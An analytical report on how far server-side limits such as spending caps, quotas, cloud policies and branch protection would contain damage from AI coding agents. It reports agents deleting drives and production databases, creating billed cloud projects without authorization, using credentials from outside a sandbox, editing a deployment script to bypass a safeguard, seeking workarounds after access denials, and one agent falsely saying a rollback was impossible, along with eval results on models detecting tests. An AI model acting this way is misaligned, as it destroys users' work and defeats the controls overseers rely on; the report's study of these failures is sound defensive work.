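The first two are probably the same incident. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* traces the LangChain story to a Medium post and a November 2025 Tech Startups article. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarizes the account by GetOnStack, the company involved. The company's system had four LangChain agents that researched market data, so it fits both descriptions. Halamish and Tokarev's summaries aren't always reliable. They also say that PocketOS permanently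 lost some data, although its founder confirmed the recovery.

In GetOnStack's account, one agent asked another for help, the second asked the first for clarification, and they continued this way for 11 days. The weekly cost of calling the model rose from $127 to $891, $6,240 and then $18,400. These figures total about $25,700, leaving more than $21,000 of the bill unexplained. GetOnStack was also developing a product to prevent such failures, so it stood to benefit from a dramatic figure.

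Retellings have also changed the date. Kelly's blog post for the software company Waxell places the loop in November 2025. But GetOnStack spent six weeks building safeguards afterwards, and the press had picked up its story by November, so the loop must have ended by mid-October.

freeCodeCamp mentions a Claude Code loop in July 2025 that cost between $16,000 and $50,000 in five hours. The range is so wide that it must be an estimate, but the problem itself is believable.

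The company that sells access to the model has no obvious reason to refuse any of these calls, because each one is valid and the traffic from stuck agents looks much like that of a customer with a lot of work.

### An alert and a hard cap

Kelly distinguishes a spending alert, which sends a message when the bill reaches a set amount but lets the calls continue, from a *hard cap*, which stops them. The difference matters most at night and on weekends, when nobody reads the message. Red Hat describes an agent error that cost $4,000 overnight, which nobody noticed until someone reviewed the invoice the following Monday.

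GetOnStack's agents cost about $110 an hour in the fourth week. With an alert at $50, they would have kept running until someone stepped in. The hard cap of $50 per conversation that Anhaia suggests would have stopped a loop running at that rate in less than half an hour.

Anhaia's code counts the cost inside the agent's program, limits the number of steps and stops if the agent repeats the same request. These are client-side guardrails, whereas a spending cap that the model provider enforces on the key or account is a server-side limit. Spending is therefore the harm in this section that a server-side limit could handle best, but someone has to set the limit. Companies also need to check whether a provider's "budget" setting blocks calls or only sends an email.

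A hard cap can take the company's customer-facing application offline if the application uses the same key as the agents and a runaway agent uses up the budget. Agents should have their own key with a lower cap. A warning at, say, 80% of the cap could also let a person raise it before useful work stops.

Cloud bills are harder to cap. If an agent starts fifty servers, refusing its next call doesn't stop the charges for those already running. Stopping them means shutting the servers down, and an automatic rule might shut down something customers need.

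### Code that met every rule

The Nx theft started with a change to the project's own code. Snyk estimates that Claude Code generated the change, which dates from 21 August. Strumpflohner says the Nx team requires the owners of the affected code to approve every pull request, but acknowledges that reviews can miss important problems.

The flaw was in a workflow that checked pull request titles. It inserted the title into a shell command without sanitizing it, so someone could put commands in the title and GitHub's machine would run them. The repository still had an old default setting that gave workflows write access. The attacker used that access to run the publishing workflow with an altered script, which sent them the team's npm token.

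As with Joe's leap-year bug, none of GitHub's conditions for merging could show that the change was safe. A person could easily have made the same mistake, and Snyk's attribution to Claude Code is only an estimate.

Other evidence suggests that flaws are common in code written by AI. A survey by Jha and colleagues cites an audit of 200 applications built mostly by prompting an AI, which found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them, most often faulty access control, such as letting one customer see another's records. These applications may have had little or no review, so the figure doesn't show how many flaws get past a careful team. The survey also cites an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than a control group but believed it was more secure, which is a reason not to rely on developers to check their own code.

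The best remaining control is to limit what merged code can access. Strumpflohner says the Nx team's critical mistake was letting anyone who gained access to the repository publish to npm. The team has since switched to trusted publishing and requires a person to approve each release with a second factor. A similar flaw could still get through review, but it would no longer give an attacker a token that can publish packages.

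### Accounts that the company doesn't run

An agent can also act on services whose settings the company doesn't control. Claude Code issue 37155 reports that the agent created a new Google Cloud project and set up billing for it without the user's authorization. Halamish and Tokarev, who also cite this issue, note that the trigger was unclear.

Google accepts such a request because account holders are normally allowed to create projects. If the account belongs to a company's Google Cloud organization, the company can take that permission away. If Joe's agent uses his personal Google account, the new project is outside the organization, so none of the company's policies apply to it.

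The Nx victims' employers had the same problem. The leaked data was in their employees' own GitHub accounts, so the employers' rulesets didn't cover it and their administrators couldn't delete it. The Nx team opened issues on leaked repositories to alert their owners, and GitHub took the repositories offline.

Even a paying customer often can't change a supplier's rules. PocketOS, for example, couldn't have added an undo window to Railway's API. But a company can choose suppliers that offer tokens with narrow permissions, and it can keep those tokens in a gateway like Cloudflare's instead of on a developer's laptop.

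### How far perimeters, rate limits and quotas help

Some widely available limits narrow these gaps. A data perimeter can block uploads to a stranger's AWS bucket, but it wouldn't have stopped the Nx upload, which went from the victims' laptops to GitHub. A company can block unknown destinations on its network, but developers need GitHub, and a network filter can't easily distinguish a company repository from a personal one.

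A *rate limit* caps how many requests a caller can make in a given time. In the incident with 2.3 million calls, the agent made about 800 a minute for 48 hours, at roughly two cents each. A limit of 100 a minute would have cut the bill from $47,000 to about $5,900. Rate limits can also slow a data leak. If a service lets each login read 1,000 customer records an hour, copying a million records would take about six weeks. But reports and backups may need to read everything, so the company may have to exempt them, and the limit doesn't slow an agent that can use an exempt login.

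A *quota* limits a total, such as the number of servers an account can run. If the quota is ten and an agent starts servers in a loop, the cloud provider refuses the eleventh. This limits the cost even where the provider has no hard spending cap, but only if the agent's credential can't raise the quota.

Neither kind of limit helps when the damage takes only one request, as with the Bitget transfer and the Nx merge, or no request, as with the deletion of 48,218 files.

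## How often do agents attempt the calls these limits refuse?

A server-side limit matters only when an agent sends a request that the limit refuses. Most published evidence on how often this happens comes from the companies that make the models. They test each model before release and publish the results in a *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks. The tests count several kinds of misbehavior, much of which would never involve a request to a server.

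### Overwriting the user's work

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers Sol, then the company's flagship model, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. One test gives the model a coding task in a workspace where the testers have planted changes and data that belong to the user, which the model should not overwrite. The previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.88 for leaving the user's work intact, against 0.83 for Sol, 0.81 for Terra and 0.73 for Luna. When the model also had to do the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

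In *GPT-5.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". But the scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, and it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without those instructions.

The test also doesn't show how often a model would try to delete a database. The score is better evidence of how carefully a model treats existing work.

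### Replaying real coding tasks

Another of OpenAI's tests is closer to a developer's everyday use of an agent. The company took coding sessions from its own staff, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had both the old and the new model produce that turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor read the model's actions and reasoning and graded any misbehavior from 0 to 4.

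Severity 3 means behavior that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, turning off monitoring, or uploading credentials to an unapproved service.

GPT-5.6 Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's use of Sol. Severity 3 covers much more than deletion, so this doesn't show that Sol destroyed data more often. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use widely, and says the absolute rates are low.

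In one case from internal use, a user had authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them under the names it was given, so it picked three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work might be lost. Deletion protection wouldn't have helped, because Sol worked inside the machines and didn't delete them.

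OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports the same kind of simulation on 54,218 tasks. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above, or one in about 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or one in about 740. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. In one example, Astra was investigating duplicate notifications when it took a secret token from a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages.

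### Ambiguous jobs in simulated workplaces

OpenAI also tests its models in simulated email, messaging, project-management and sales applications. The instructions are ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task can be completed safely. The company ran the test with and without a *confirmation policy*, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default.

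| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Weakening security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Leaking data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |

Sol's destructive actions fell from 2.9% to zero with the policy, which is only an instruction. Instructions can make attempts rarer, even though they can't block them.

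Without the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions 13 times as often as it took destructive actions. Server-side limits usually allow such transactions, as they did the Bitget transfer.

Astra is no longer OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

### Credentials from outside the sandbox

In a test closer to the problem of inherited credentials, Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2, the newest of the three, in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026).

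That is a large improvement between models, but 3.1% is still about one in 32 scenarios. The test counts any use of outside material, whether or not it did damage. On a developer's laptop without a sandbox, there may be no such boundary.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are much lower. For the earlier Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported some unwanted actions aimed at finishing the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single model response, and a coding session contains many. If a session had 50 completions (an invented number), a rate of 0.01% per completion would mean such actions in up to one session in 200.

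### Desktop agents that press on

In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) found much higher rates in agents that operate a whole desktop with mouse and keyboard. The researchers, from the University of California, Riverside, Microsoft and Nvidia, tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, with 90 tasks on a virtual computer. A third of the tasks looked harmless until the agent saw the context, a third left out information the agent needed, and a third were contradictory or impossible.

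In one task, the user asked the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder held two scripts, and agents often chose one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. In another task, the user asked for 20,000 GB of disk space, which the machine couldn't provide. When the ordinary disk tool failed, agents tried more powerful commands and sometimes left the machine unable to start.

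On average, the agents showed an intention to continue regardless in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate of intention, 63.3%, and carried it out in 38.9% of tasks. Prompts that told the agents to consider safety or to pause before acting reduced the risk, but it remained substantial.

The two smallest models intended the unwanted action in more than 84% of tasks but carried it out in only about a fifth, mostly because they weren't capable enough. A weak agent that rarely causes damage can therefore cause it more often as its model improves, unless its judgment improves too.

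A model graded the runs, and its grades matched human labels in 93.75% of a 48-run sample. But Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs until they reliably provoked this behavior. The 80.8% is therefore the rate on tasks designed to provoke it, for models that are now more than a year old.

### Why rates at work may differ

Most of these tests probably overstate how often an agent goes wrong in a normal session, because the testers looked for situations where models fail. Many testers also ran the model without the safeguards it has in real use.

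Models increasingly recognize tests and may behave better when they do, which would lower the measured rates. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed that it suspected a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 also says it may be in a test more often than other recent Claude models do, and Anthropic says that makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

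Transformer, a publication about AI, raised the concern that Astra might be behaving well to pass the test. OpenAI checked this by leaving out every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This supports the comparison between the two models, but the check can't account for suspicions a model doesn't voice.

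Mowshowitz objects more broadly to companies drawing conclusions about a model's alignment from tests on everyday tasks, in *GPT 6 Astra the System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. The objection has less force here, because a coding agent runs into server-side limits during everyday tasks. But OpenAI's staff aren't typical users, and the company treats the simulation as a signal about its internal use, not a direct measure of what happens elsewhere.

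Rare events are also hard to measure. If a model makes no destructive attempt in *n* independent test runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 clean runs that resemble real work. A large company could still see several attempts a month from a model that scored 0.0% on a smaller test.

### After a refusal

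When a service refuses an agent's call, the agent can stop, ask the user, or look for another way to finish the task. Looking for another way is the risky response. At PocketOS, an agent turned to another token after a login failed.

OpenAI tested this with tasks that begin just after the model has run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. The model should respect the barrier. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tasks were mostly low, and many of the workarounds would plausibly have failed against the safeguards in a real system.

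The wording of a refusal seems to matter. In a similar test, a second model reviewed risky commands, and each denial told the agent not to try anything substantively similar. Sol tried to get around the denial in only 5% of runs, usually by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. The two tests differ in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, an agent that sees only an error code has little reason to think that someone meant to forbid the action.

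Astra didn't always stop in the simulated coding tasks either. In one, a user asked it to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed production deployments only from main. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception, which the user hadn't asked it to do, and then tried to deploy. In another, an application blocked it from adding test users to a workspace, so it tried to create the memberships directly in the database.

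Astra could get around both barriers because it could edit the script that contained the first, and the second covered the application but not the database behind it. A rule in the deployment service, or a database role without the right to add members, could have refused the second attempt as well.

### From a rate to a number of attempts

Suppose that one agent session in 10,000 includes an attempt to destroy something, and that a company's agents run 5,000 sessions a day. Both figures are invented. The company should expect an attempt every two days on average, or about 180 a year. If the attempts are independent, only about 3% of weeks would pass without one.

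The invented rate is plausible. If a sixth (also an invented figure) of Astra's severity-3 flags involved destruction, the rate would be close to one in 10,000 tasks.

Now suppose the company switches to a model that attempts destructive calls half as often, once in 20,000 sessions. The new model is also more useful, so the company triples its use to 15,000 sessions a day. It should now expect three attempts every four days instead of two, even though each session is less likely to include one.

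Growth on that scale is plausible, since Anthropic's daily code merges rose more than tenfold between May and September 2026. Sessions are also getting longer as developers hand over larger tasks. If each turn carries a small risk, a 40-turn session carries about twice the risk of a 20-turn one, a difference that can't be seen by counting sessions.

Agents will sometimes look for another way after a refusal. If they did so as often as Astra did after an access error, the 180 refusals a year in the first example would lead to about 35 attempted workarounds. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate, there would be about 115. Their success would depend on whether the company's other limits covered the second route and which other credentials the agent could find.

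## How many organizations have these limits switched on?

An agent's workaround is more likely to fail at a company that has turned on several of these limits. AWS, GitHub and npm store the settings and could count how many customers use each one, but they publish little. Most public figures come from companies that monitor their customers' systems, researchers who scan public code, and the registries. A fair amount of data is available on package publishing, some on cloud policies and branch rules, and almost none on database settings.

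### Organization policies on AWS

Datadog is the main source on cloud policies. In September 2026 it examined data from thousands of its customers and found that 96% used AWS Organizations, which a company needs before it can apply SCPs.

The share with a policy that blocks anything may be far below 96%, because the default SCP allows every action and SCPs have no effect if a company's only account is its management account. A year earlier, Datadog (2025) used a stricter measure and found that 86% of companies had several accounts in an organization and 70% had all their accounts in an organization. Because the measures differ, the change from 86% to 96% isn't evidence of growth.

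Data perimeters, the conditions that refuse a valid credential used from the wrong place, are easier to compare from year to year. Datadog found them at 55% of companies, up from 40% in 2025. A company can build one in several places and may use more than one:

| Where the company set the condition | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S3 bucket policies | 33% | 47% |
| Policies on private network connections to AWS services | 13% | 19% |
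| SCPs | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| Resource control policies (RCPs) | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 40% | 55% |

Most of the total comes from bucket policies, which an account's administrator can normally edit. If Joe's agent has his administrator login, it can probably remove the condition. The only limits Joe can't change are SCPs and RCPs, and about one company in 43 used an SCP this way. That share more than tripled in a year, though a small part of the rise may be because Datadog counted three newer conditions this time.

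### What the 2.3% leaves out

Datadog counted an SCP only if it used at least one of 15 conditions, which concern the network a request comes from or the accounts and organizations involved, so its figure doesn't show how many companies deny deletions. The SCP that reserves deletion for an emergency role uses `aws:PrincipalArn`, which isn't one of the 15. Joe's company could attach that SCP to every production account and still not be counted in the 2.3%. The figure would include a company whose only SCP blocks logins from unknown networks, even if its administrators can delete anything from the office.

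The true share of companies that deny deletions could therefore be well above or below 2.3%. It seems more likely to be higher, because a rule that denies deletions is easier to write than a network condition that doesn't break AWS's own services, but that is a guess.

Datadog also found that 14% of companies ran virtual machines in the management account, up from 9% in 2025. The share with resources that SCPs don't restrict is probably higher, because this figure leaves out companies that have only databases or buckets in that account.

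Credentials are getting older on AWS as well. The share of IAM users (logins that a company creates inside an AWS account) with an access key more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. npm now sets an expiry date on every new publishing token, but an AWS access key works until someone disables it.

Deployment pipelines have improved more. Among companies that use GitHub Actions with AWS, 54% now rely only on short-lived identities, up from 37% in 2024. The share is 22% for Google Cloud and 5% for Azure. These identities work much like trusted publishing and leave no stored key for an agent to find. Datadog gives no figures for Azure Policy or Google Cloud's deny policies.

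### Who is in the sample, and who answers a survey

Every organization in this sample pays Datadog to monitor its systems. Such a company probably has staff who look after its cloud accounts, so the figures may overstate how common these limits are elsewhere. A three-person startup with one AWS account and no monitoring is unlikely to be in the sample, and its developers may be the kind who give an agent an administrator login. Datadog also sells cloud security products, so it has some interest in finding gaps.

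A company counts as having a perimeter if it has a condition on just one bucket, even if it has 400 others without one. The 55% is therefore a poor guide to the proportion of buckets that have this protection.

Surveys aren't limited to one vendor's customers, but they depend on what people believe about their employer. Red Hat's *The state of cloud-native security* (2026) is based on an online survey of 600 IT professionals at companies with 100 or more employees, conducted in August and September 2025. 74% said their company used identity and access management, and 49% said it signed and verified container images, which lets a server check where packaged software came from before running it.

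The 74% is hard to interpret. Anyone with an AWS, Azure or Google Cloud account uses the provider's identity system, so many of the other 26% may have been thinking of a separate product. The question also covers a whole category of tools, so a company could answer yes even if every developer is an administrator.

The respondents also seem to have rated their companies generously. Red Hat found that 56% called their company's daily approach to security highly proactive, but only 39% said it had a well-defined strategy, so at least 17% gave the high rating without reporting such a strategy. To find out whether a particular setting is on, data read from the systems is better evidence than a survey, even if the sample is skewed.

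### Databases and buckets

Public figures on how many organizations use deletion protection, file versioning or retention locks are hard to find. Neither Datadog nor Red Hat reports any. Outside researchers can't collect them by scanning, because these settings are visible only to people with a login to the account.

The share of databases with deletion protection could fall as scripts and agents create more databases, because AWS leaves the protection off by default on the command line. Companies can avoid this by turning it on in their templates.

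Even a good count would need careful interpretation. A company with one production database and 40 test databases might sensibly protect only the production one, and then only about 2% of its databases would be protected. The important figure is how many production databases have protection, and nobody can count those until someone has labeled the databases.

A company can at least check its own. This command lists the RDS databases in one region that have deletion protection off:

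```
aws rds describe-db-instances --query 'DBInstances[?!DeletionProtection].DBInstanceIdentifier'
```

For Aurora, the setting belongs to the cluster, so the company has to check its clusters separately.

### Branch protection on public repositories

Researchers can scan public code, and many use Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It scores a repository from 0 to 10 on practices such as branch protection and code review.

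Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, collected scores for 146,951 GitHub repositories of npm packages. Only 14% scored above zero on branch protection, and 24% on code review. Even the 14% may overstate adoption, because a repository can score above zero on branch protection by blocking force pushes and deletions without requiring a review.

However, most of these repositories are dormant. In the same data, 86.7% scored zero for maintenance, and a developer's agent is unlikely to push to a project that nobody has touched for a year. The published figures don't show how much the 13.3% with some maintenance overlap with the 14% with some branch protection, so branch protection could be either nearly universal or rare among active projects.

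The sample also leaves out repositories that hold several packages, which are common in large projects. Larger projects seem to use branch protection more. In a study of the 250 most-starred projects on GitHub by the security company Arnica, those with more contributors were more likely to have branch protection, but few of the 250 used code owners (Abraham, 2022, *How Top Open Source Projects Protect Their Code*).

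An older scan, *OpenSSF Scorecard* (2022), found some branch protection on about 10% of packages on both npm and PyPI. The difference between 10% and 14% isn't reliable evidence of growth, because the two studies chose their packages differently.

Scorecard also produces an overall score. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median of 2.9 out of 10 for 5,937 research software repositories, compared with 3.9 for projects of the Apache Software Foundation, which oversees many widely used open-source programs. The score combines many practices, so a low score doesn't prove that a repository's main branch is unprotected.

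*Automated Code Review Assignments* (2025) reports that the median code owners file has two rules, and that 40% of repositories with such a file have only one. These rules tend to cover either at most 10% of a repository's files or at least 90%.

A CODEOWNERS file that covers only a few paths can still be useful. Common targets include the GitHub workflows folder and `package.json`, which help determine what a build runs, so one or two rules may cover some of the most sensitive files. But the file alone doesn't show whether the team requires the owner's approval.

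### What an outsider can't see

An outside scan can miss the exemptions that matter most when an agent inherits a developer's credentials. Anyone can see whether a branch in a public GitHub repository is protected and which rules an active ruleset contains. But only people with administrative access can see the full settings of the older branch protection, including whether it applies to administrators. A ruleset's bypass list is visible only to people who can edit the ruleset.

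If Bashi AI's repository had been public in August, a scan would have found a protected main branch with a required review, even though most merges skipped it.

Scans also contain errors. *OpenSSF Scorecard* reports a manual check of 50 packages that found 13 for which the tool had failed to produce a branch-protection score. In some cases it had looked for a branch that didn't exist, and in others it had missed an existing one. The tool also checks only the default branch and release branches, so its results don't show whether a team's other branches are protected.

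The biggest gap in scans like these is private repositories, which they can't reach and where companies keep most of the code they deploy. GitHub's free plan doesn't offer branch protection for private repositories, so the share that have it on that plan is zero. On paid plans the share could be far higher than 14%, since a company that faces an audit, as Bashi AI did, has a reason to turn reviews on.

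### Trusted publishing on PyPI

PyPI has the best public data because it has recorded since early 2024 whether each file was uploaded through trusted publishing. According to PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025), the share rose from about 10% of files in February 2024 to over 25% in October 2025.

The number of files uploaded to PyPI also grew, from 241,000 to 377,000 a month. Trusted publishing accounted for about half of that growth, while files uploaded without it rose from about 217,000 to roughly 280,000 a month.

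At the end of 2025, more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing, about 7% of the more than 700,000 projects on PyPI (PyPI, 2025). These projects supplied more than 20% of the year's uploads, which suggests that they release more often than the rest.

### The same question on npm and crates.io

On npm and crates.io, outsiders have to work from the public record of each release. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) covers the latest release, as of May 2026, of each package on crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language). It counts a package if that release had an *attestation*, a signed record of the pipeline that produced it, or, on crates.io, a record of trusted publishing. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) looks for similar evidence on any release, but only among packages with at least four releases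 between April 2024 and September 2026.

| Source | What it counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solarin and colleagues | Packages whose latest release has such a record | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry | May 2026 |
| PyPI | Projects using trusted publishing | About 7% | December 2025 |
| PyPI | Files uploaded through trusted publishing in one month | Over 25% | October 2025 |
| Santos-Grueiro | Regularly updated crates with such a record on any release | 13% | September 2026 |
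| Santos-Grueiro | Randomly drawn, regularly updated npm packages with provenance | 25.9% | September 2026 |
| Santos-Grueiro | Popular, regularly updated npm packages with provenance | 51.4% | September 2026 |

The figures differ so much mainly because they cover different packages. Registries hold hundreds of thousands of packages that few people use, and most of these have never adopted any of the limits. The low figures are more relevant for estimating whether a randomly chosen maintainer's agent could publish with a leftover token, while the high ones are a better guide to the packages that companies install every day.

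These shares don't show how many packages refuse tokens. On npm, a pipeline can publish with a stored token and still attach provenance, and trusted publishing alone doesn't turn tokens off. Santos-Grueiro could check for token refusal on crates.io, where 18 of the 26 sampled crates with a trusted publisher had turned on the setting that refuses token uploads. After adopting trusted publishing, the 26 crates released only 3 of 519 versions with a token, but an agent that found an old token for one of the eight crates without that setting could probably still publish.

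Use on crates.io is growing quickly from a low base. Tobias Bieniek, who built the feature there, reported some time after its July 2025 release that over 770 crates had set it up. By May 2026, Solarin and colleagues found 5,206 crates whose latest release had used it.

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) states that trusted publishing covers "a large majority of npm publishers by CI provider". Most maintainers who publish from a pipeline could therefore turn it on, but the statement doesn't show how many have. In August, InfoQ (2026) described both trusted and staged publishing as opt-in and unevenly adopted.

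Some maintainers were advised to hold off on trusted publishing. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts JavaScript projects such as Node.js, called it the future but not yet ready for critical projects. Its objections included that a package could still accept token uploads after the switch, that someone who took over an account could turn the feature off, and that maintainers had to set up each package by hand. Maintainers can now configure many npm packages at once, and they can disallow tokens for a package, but an attacker with full control of the account remains a problem.

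The packages that have adopted these methods probably came from better-run projects to begin with. Solarin and colleagues could rebuild published packages from source more often when the packages had attestations. When they ignored the attestations, their success rate on the same packages fell by at most 3.6 percentage points, so most of the advantage came from how those projects work. If the same holds for other limits, the projects without them are the most likely to have old tokens in settings files and no review.

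### Limits that nobody has to turn on

Organizations don't need to switch on some limits because the service applies them to everyone. PyPI has required two-factor authentication since 1 January 2024. npm never lets anyone reuse a version number. Since June 2026, according to GitHub, npm has put high-impact accounts into read-only mode for 72 hours when their owners change the email address or use a recovery code.

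Fewer users adopt the stronger option when it is optional. At the end of 2025, PyPI reported that just over 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant second factor, such as a security key. This protects the account at login but doesn't prevent uploads with an API token.

Outsiders can't count how many npm releases needed a second factor. Santos-Grueiro points out that npm knows whether a token or a logged-in person published each version, but its public records don't show which. The count will matter less if npm goes ahead with its planned January change, which would extend the second factor to packages whose maintainers never changed a setting.

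## How much of the recorded damage would these limits have stopped?

Whether a limit would have stopped a loss depends on more than adoption. Some losses happen on the developer's laptop, where no service is involved. Even when a limit is on, it may not cover the call the agent makes, or the agent's credential may let it turn the limit off.

### Four conditions

A server-side limit *absorbs* a harm if it refuses the act or lets the owner undo it. Four things have to be true:

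1. The act passes through a server that could refuse or undo it.
2. The limit is on.
3. The limit covers that call.
4. The agent's credential can't lift the limit.

For limits that undo damage, such as a backup, the third condition means that the copy contains the lost data and someone notices the loss in time to use it. The fourth means that the credential can't delete the copy.

The share of harms absorbed is the product of four probabilities:

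```
absorbed share = P(server)
               × P(on, given server)
               × P(covers the call, given server and on)
               × P(credential can't lift it, given all of the above)
```

Each probability applies only to the cases left after the previous step, because the conditions tend to occur together. A company that has moved permission to delete databases to a reserved role has probably turned on deletion protection too. The companies in incident reports may also be less careful than average, so a limit could be on at half of all companies but at a much smaller share of those that lost data.

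### Nine incidents, six of them on the laptop

Adversa AI, which sells security software for agents, lists nine cases from June 2025 to July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data.

| Date | Agent | Main loss | Through a server? | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Cursor | Everything on a developer's computer | No | Partly |
| July 2025 | Replit's agent | SaaStr's production database | Yes | Yes |
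| October 2025 | Claude Code | All of a user's own files on a Linux system | No | No |
| November 2025 | Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent | A folder of files | No | No |
| November 2025 | Antigravity, Google's agent-based code editor | An entire drive | No | No |
| December 2025 | Cursor | About 70 project files | No | Partly |
| December 2025 | Claude Code | A Mac user's home folder | No | No |
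| December 2025 | Kiro | Part of a live AWS service | Yes | Yes |
| July 2026 | Claude Code | A live Supabase database | Yes | Yes |

The six local losses mostly came from small errors in commands. Antigravity ran a command to clear a cache folder without putting quotation marks around the folder's path, which contained spaces, so Windows read only the first part of the path and deleted the D: drive. On the Mac, Claude Code was cleaning up an old project and added `~/`, the user's home folder, to the end of a list of folders to delete.

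No server received these commands, so the first condition isn't met. Copies already on a server can still sometimes restore part of what was lost locally. The developer whose computer Cursor emptied recovered some files from Google Drive and GitHub. In the December case, Cursor also stopped test processes on two remote machines, but its main damage was to local files.

That leaves three of the nine, or a third, for the other conditions.

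### Why none of the three servers refused

At Replit, nothing on the server enforced the code freeze, so the second condition failed. Deletion protection wouldn't have helped either. *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database* (Tianzhou, 2026), a post from a company that sells database tools, reports that the agent ran `npm run db:push`, which changes a database's tables over an ordinary connection. But the rollback met all four conditions. It was available, it covered dropped tables, and the agent hadn't destroyed the saved versions, although it claimed it had.

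At Amazon, Kiro would normally have needed a second person's approval to act on the live system, but the engineer's role didn't require it. The fourth condition fits this case most closely, because the credential itself let Kiro bypass the limit.

The Supabase loss fails the third condition whether or not deletion protection was on, because Prisma emptied the tables through a database connection.

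No server-side limit blocked any of the nine deletions. Replit's undo worked as designed, while the recoveries at Amazon and on Supabase took hours. The limits already in place therefore contained the damage from one of the nine, or from three if slow recoveries count.

### Multiplying the conditions

The example below considers how much of this kind of damage the limits might stop if companies set them up well or badly. Its values are only illustrative because nobody has measured the last three probabilities.

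About a third of the recorded cases reach a server. If the limit is on in half of those, covers the call in 70% of the cases where it is on, and can't be changed with the credential in 60% of the cases it covers, it would have stopped 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 7%, of all recorded cases.

If every company turned the limits on, chose them to match the calls agents make, and reserved the power to lift them for accounts that agents can't use, the share would rise to about 29% (1/3 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.95).

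The second company's limits would have stopped four times as much of the recorded damage as the first's, but neither company could have stopped more than 33%, because two thirds of the losses involved no request to a server.

Starting from the 7% case, perfecting one condition at a time raises the share to:

- 14% if every limit is on;
- 12% if no credential on a laptop can lift a limit;
- 10% if the limits cover every call.

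Turning limits on helps most in this example only because that condition has the lowest value. If a company's developers all work as administrators, the last condition might be 0.2 instead of 0.6, which would lower the total to about 2%. That company would gain most by changing who can lift its limits.

The one-third figure is also uncertain. Even if the nine cases were a random sample, which they are not, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reached a server would be about 12% to 65%. Adversa's list omits three cases that reached a server: the PocketOS deletion, which the AI Incident Database records on its *Railway API* page; the loss of DataTalks.Club's course platform, which the same database lists under *AWS RDS*; and a case Prisma describes, in which an agent asked to change one field dropped 87 tables. Adding them raises the share to six of twelve, or half.

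The share falls back to six of fifteen, or 40%, when three local losses are added: the 48,218 files that Claude Code deleted through Windows junctions and two 700 GB deletions, one by Codex and one by Claude. With a value between a third and a half, the well-configured company would absorb 29% to 43% of these losses.

The two best-documented of the added server cases fail different conditions. At PocketOS, Railway's undo window didn't cover deletions through the API. DataTalks.Club added deletion protection only after the loss. Its founder told Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that he hadn't also added separate cloud accounts or an approval pipeline because they can be excessive for a project run by one person. Without them, an agent with his administrator login could still turn deletion protection off.

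### Losses that reach customers

Counting incidents gives equal weight to a lost folder and a lost booking system. Cursor mostly harmed one developer when it emptied that developer's computer, but when PocketOS lost its database, car rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings.

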